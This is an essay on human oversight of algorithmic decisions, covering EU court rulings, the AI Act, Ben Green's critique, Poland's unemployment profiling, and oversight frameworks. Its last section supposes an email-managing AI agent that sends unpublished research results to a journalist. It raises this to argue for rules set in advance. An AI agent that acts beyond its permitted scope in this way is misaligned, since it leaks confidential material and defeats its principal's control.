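The best-known ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

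The court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

This makes it harder for a credit agency to avoid responsibility by pointing out that someone else signed the decision. The court didn't examine what the bank's staff had done with each application, though, so the ruling is only indirectly about token review. How often people follow a score is also an imperfect test of whether they are thinking. Two banks might each depart from the score in 1 percent of cases, one because its staff read every file and found the score nearly always right, and the other because its staff hardly read any. To tell the two banks apart, a court would need to know what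 the staff looked at.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it believed they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a good deal of income, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that they had no personal contact with the company about the closures. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says the court therefore treated the closures as based solely on automated decision-making.

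The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that the drivers needed to understand the decisions. Without any information about a review, a driver can't show that it was only a formality. But the drivers had to go through two courts to get this ruling, and most people who lose an account won't do that.

### What a signature is worth

Suppose a lender makes a million automated decisions a year and pays its reviewers €30 an hour. Reviewing each decision for 15 minutes would cost €7.5 million a year, while glancing at each for 30 seconds would cost €250,000. If either is enough to take the decisions outside Article 22, the lender saves €7.25 million a year by having reviewers sign off on decisions without properly assessing them.

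The two rulings make token review riskier, but not necessarily unprofitable. The maximum fine for breaking Article 22 is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the fine were €20 million, token review would still be cheaper for the lender unless the chance of being fined was over 36 percent a year. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, but regulators would need to inspect companies often to change the result.

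The AI Act mostly avoids this incentive, because it regulates a system according to its use, whether or not a person approves the output. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report). A provider can't avoid this classification by requiring human intervention, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. The provider can still argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system does only minor preparatory work, but must document that assessment and register the system.

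The Act could still create a market for signatures at a later stage, since a deployer has to appoint an overseer and can easily do so only on paper. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement. Those records would help an inspector, although a company could have its reviewers reverse a few decisions for show.

American rules are more scattered. California's privacy regulator has tried to define real human involvement in its rules on automated decisions, which businesses already using such systems must follow from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is much clearer than "solely", although it doesn't set a minimum review time either. Some states also require a doctor's decision before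 a health insurer can refuse care.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memo doesn't apply to private employers.

### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a suitable person can oversee the machine. Ben Green disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human input.

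Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Experiments show that people often miss an algorithm's mistakes and override it when it is right. Explanations and formal discretion haven't reliably fixed this.

His second argument is that a policy that doesn't work can be worse than none. It reassures the public, so an agency can adopt an algorithm that people would otherwise reject. Something similar happened in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a secret commercial algorithm in sentencing, partly because the score wouldn't determine the sentence. An ineffective policy also lets the agency and the algorithm's vendor blame the official who was supposed to catch mistakes.

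Poland is an example of the first problem. From 2014, job centres there used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on their personal details and interview answers. The group determined what help they could get, and people in the third group often got very little. Clerks could change the result if they thought it was wrong. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks did so in only 0.58 percent of cases.

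As with the two banks, a low override rate doesn't prove bad oversight, but it is hard to believe that a short interview sorted people that well. If the program was wrong about one person in ten, the clerks corrected at most 5.8 percent of its errors. Niklas later mentioned lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the process was objective. Training in how the program worked might have helped with the last, but not the other two. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal found part of the system's legal basis unconstitutional, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

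Green wants government agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would move the burden of proof from the person harmed by a bad decision to the agency that wants to use the software.

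An agency could collect some of this evidence by planting known errors among its reviewers' ordinary cases. Suppose that reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted errors and spoil 20 of 400 right answers. In the override formula, c is then 0.4, o is 0.05, and c/o is 8. These reviewers would improve the accuracy of a program that is right 85 percent of the time, where the threshold is 5.7, but would reduce the accuracy of one that is right 95 percent of the time. In the second case, the agency could justify keeping them only if missed errors were sufficiently more harmful than spoiled right answers.

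Such a test has limits. Reviewers may be more alert if planted errors are much more common than real ones. If only 1 percent of real cases contain errors, an agency would need to mix 100 planted errors into 10,000 cases to match that rate. In some areas, such as bail, nobody knows the right answer even afterwards. Updating the program would also make the results out of date.

Green's first argument is also too sweeping if he means that people can never oversee algorithms well. The law students who checked debt cases with an AI assistant did better than the assistant alone, and about a tenth of the bail judges did better than their algorithm. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim. If oversight sometimes works and often doesn't, it is reasonable to ask for evidence in each case. The most serious drawback is delay, because officials who work without an algorithm in the meantime also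 make mistakes, sometimes more of them.

### The case that oversight can be designed

Some researchers accept most of Green's evidence but think it reflects badly designed jobs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs four things:

1. Causal power, so that the overseer can change the system's behaviour or its effects.
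2. Access to the relevant information about the system and the situation.
3. Self-control, which includes being alert enough to act on what they know.
4. Suitable intentions, meaning that they actually want to prevent the harm.

The Polish clerks had causal power, because they could change a person's group with a few clicks. They apparently lacked the time to learn enough about each case, and fear of their supervisors gave them a reason to leave the result unchanged. The list is useful because each missing condition needs a different remedy. Overseers who can't see the errors need better information rather than more authority, and even that won't help if their employer rewards agreement. Article 26 covers the first two conditions fairly well through authority, competence and training, but barely addresses an overseer's motives.

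In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a framework for whole organisations, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an organisation can't show that its oversight works merely by appointing an overseer.

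The framework separates the work from its oversight. In its example, an AI looks for bleeding in brain scans and a radiologist uses the AI's output to make a diagnosis. Both belong to the "task layer". The "oversight layer" includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a decline in the AI's performance. The first radiologist may still catch individual errors, but she isn't the hospital's only protection against a bad system.

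Oversight can also work at different speeds. One person might correct a single report before it causes harm, while developers review weeks of results and retrain the system, and a compliance officer checks that everyone follows the rules. This is better than relying on a lone reviewer, because some problems can't be seen in any single case. A clerk who sees one unemployed person at a time can't easily tell that the program treats single mothers worse than other people, but someone with all the results could.

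Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly difficult goals for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy. They share Green's worry that bad oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They offer a template and apply it to several fields, but don't test whether organisations that follow it have fewer accidents.

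Tests of the individual measures have had mixed results. Making information easier to find helped the law students, but in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the restriction that helped also left the overseer with nothing to decide.

Authority to override an AI is clearly not enough. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. A stop button also can't solve problems with the fourth condition. In interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

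### Overseeing AI agents

Article 14 fits best when a system produces a result and waits for someone to accept it, but AI agents take many small steps towards a goal, often without waiting. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's email. It sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She might as well do the work herself if she approves every step, but if she only looks at monthly totals, she may learn too late that the agent has sent unpublished results to a journalist.

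They propose that she do much of the oversight beforehand. She would write down what the agent may do, what it must never do, which values it should respect, and when it has to stop and ask her. Afterwards she would read its logs and reasons, and revise the rules. She could still intervene during the work, but mainly in the situations she chose in advance.

Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14, which requires oversight that suits the system's autonomy. That seems right if the agent reliably recognises when to ask. But Article 14 also requires that overseers be able, as appropriate, to override the system "in any particular situation", and a person can't override an action she learns about the next day. For anything irreversible, such as sending confidential data, the rules would have to make the agent wait.

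The proposal also requires the person who sets the rules to answer for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. To answer for it, she has to explain and justify her choices to the people affected, which is different from paying damages or losing her job. This is fair to the research leader, who chose the agent, wrote its rules and can switch it off, but it would be unfair to an employee whose company wrote the rules and only had him sign the logs.
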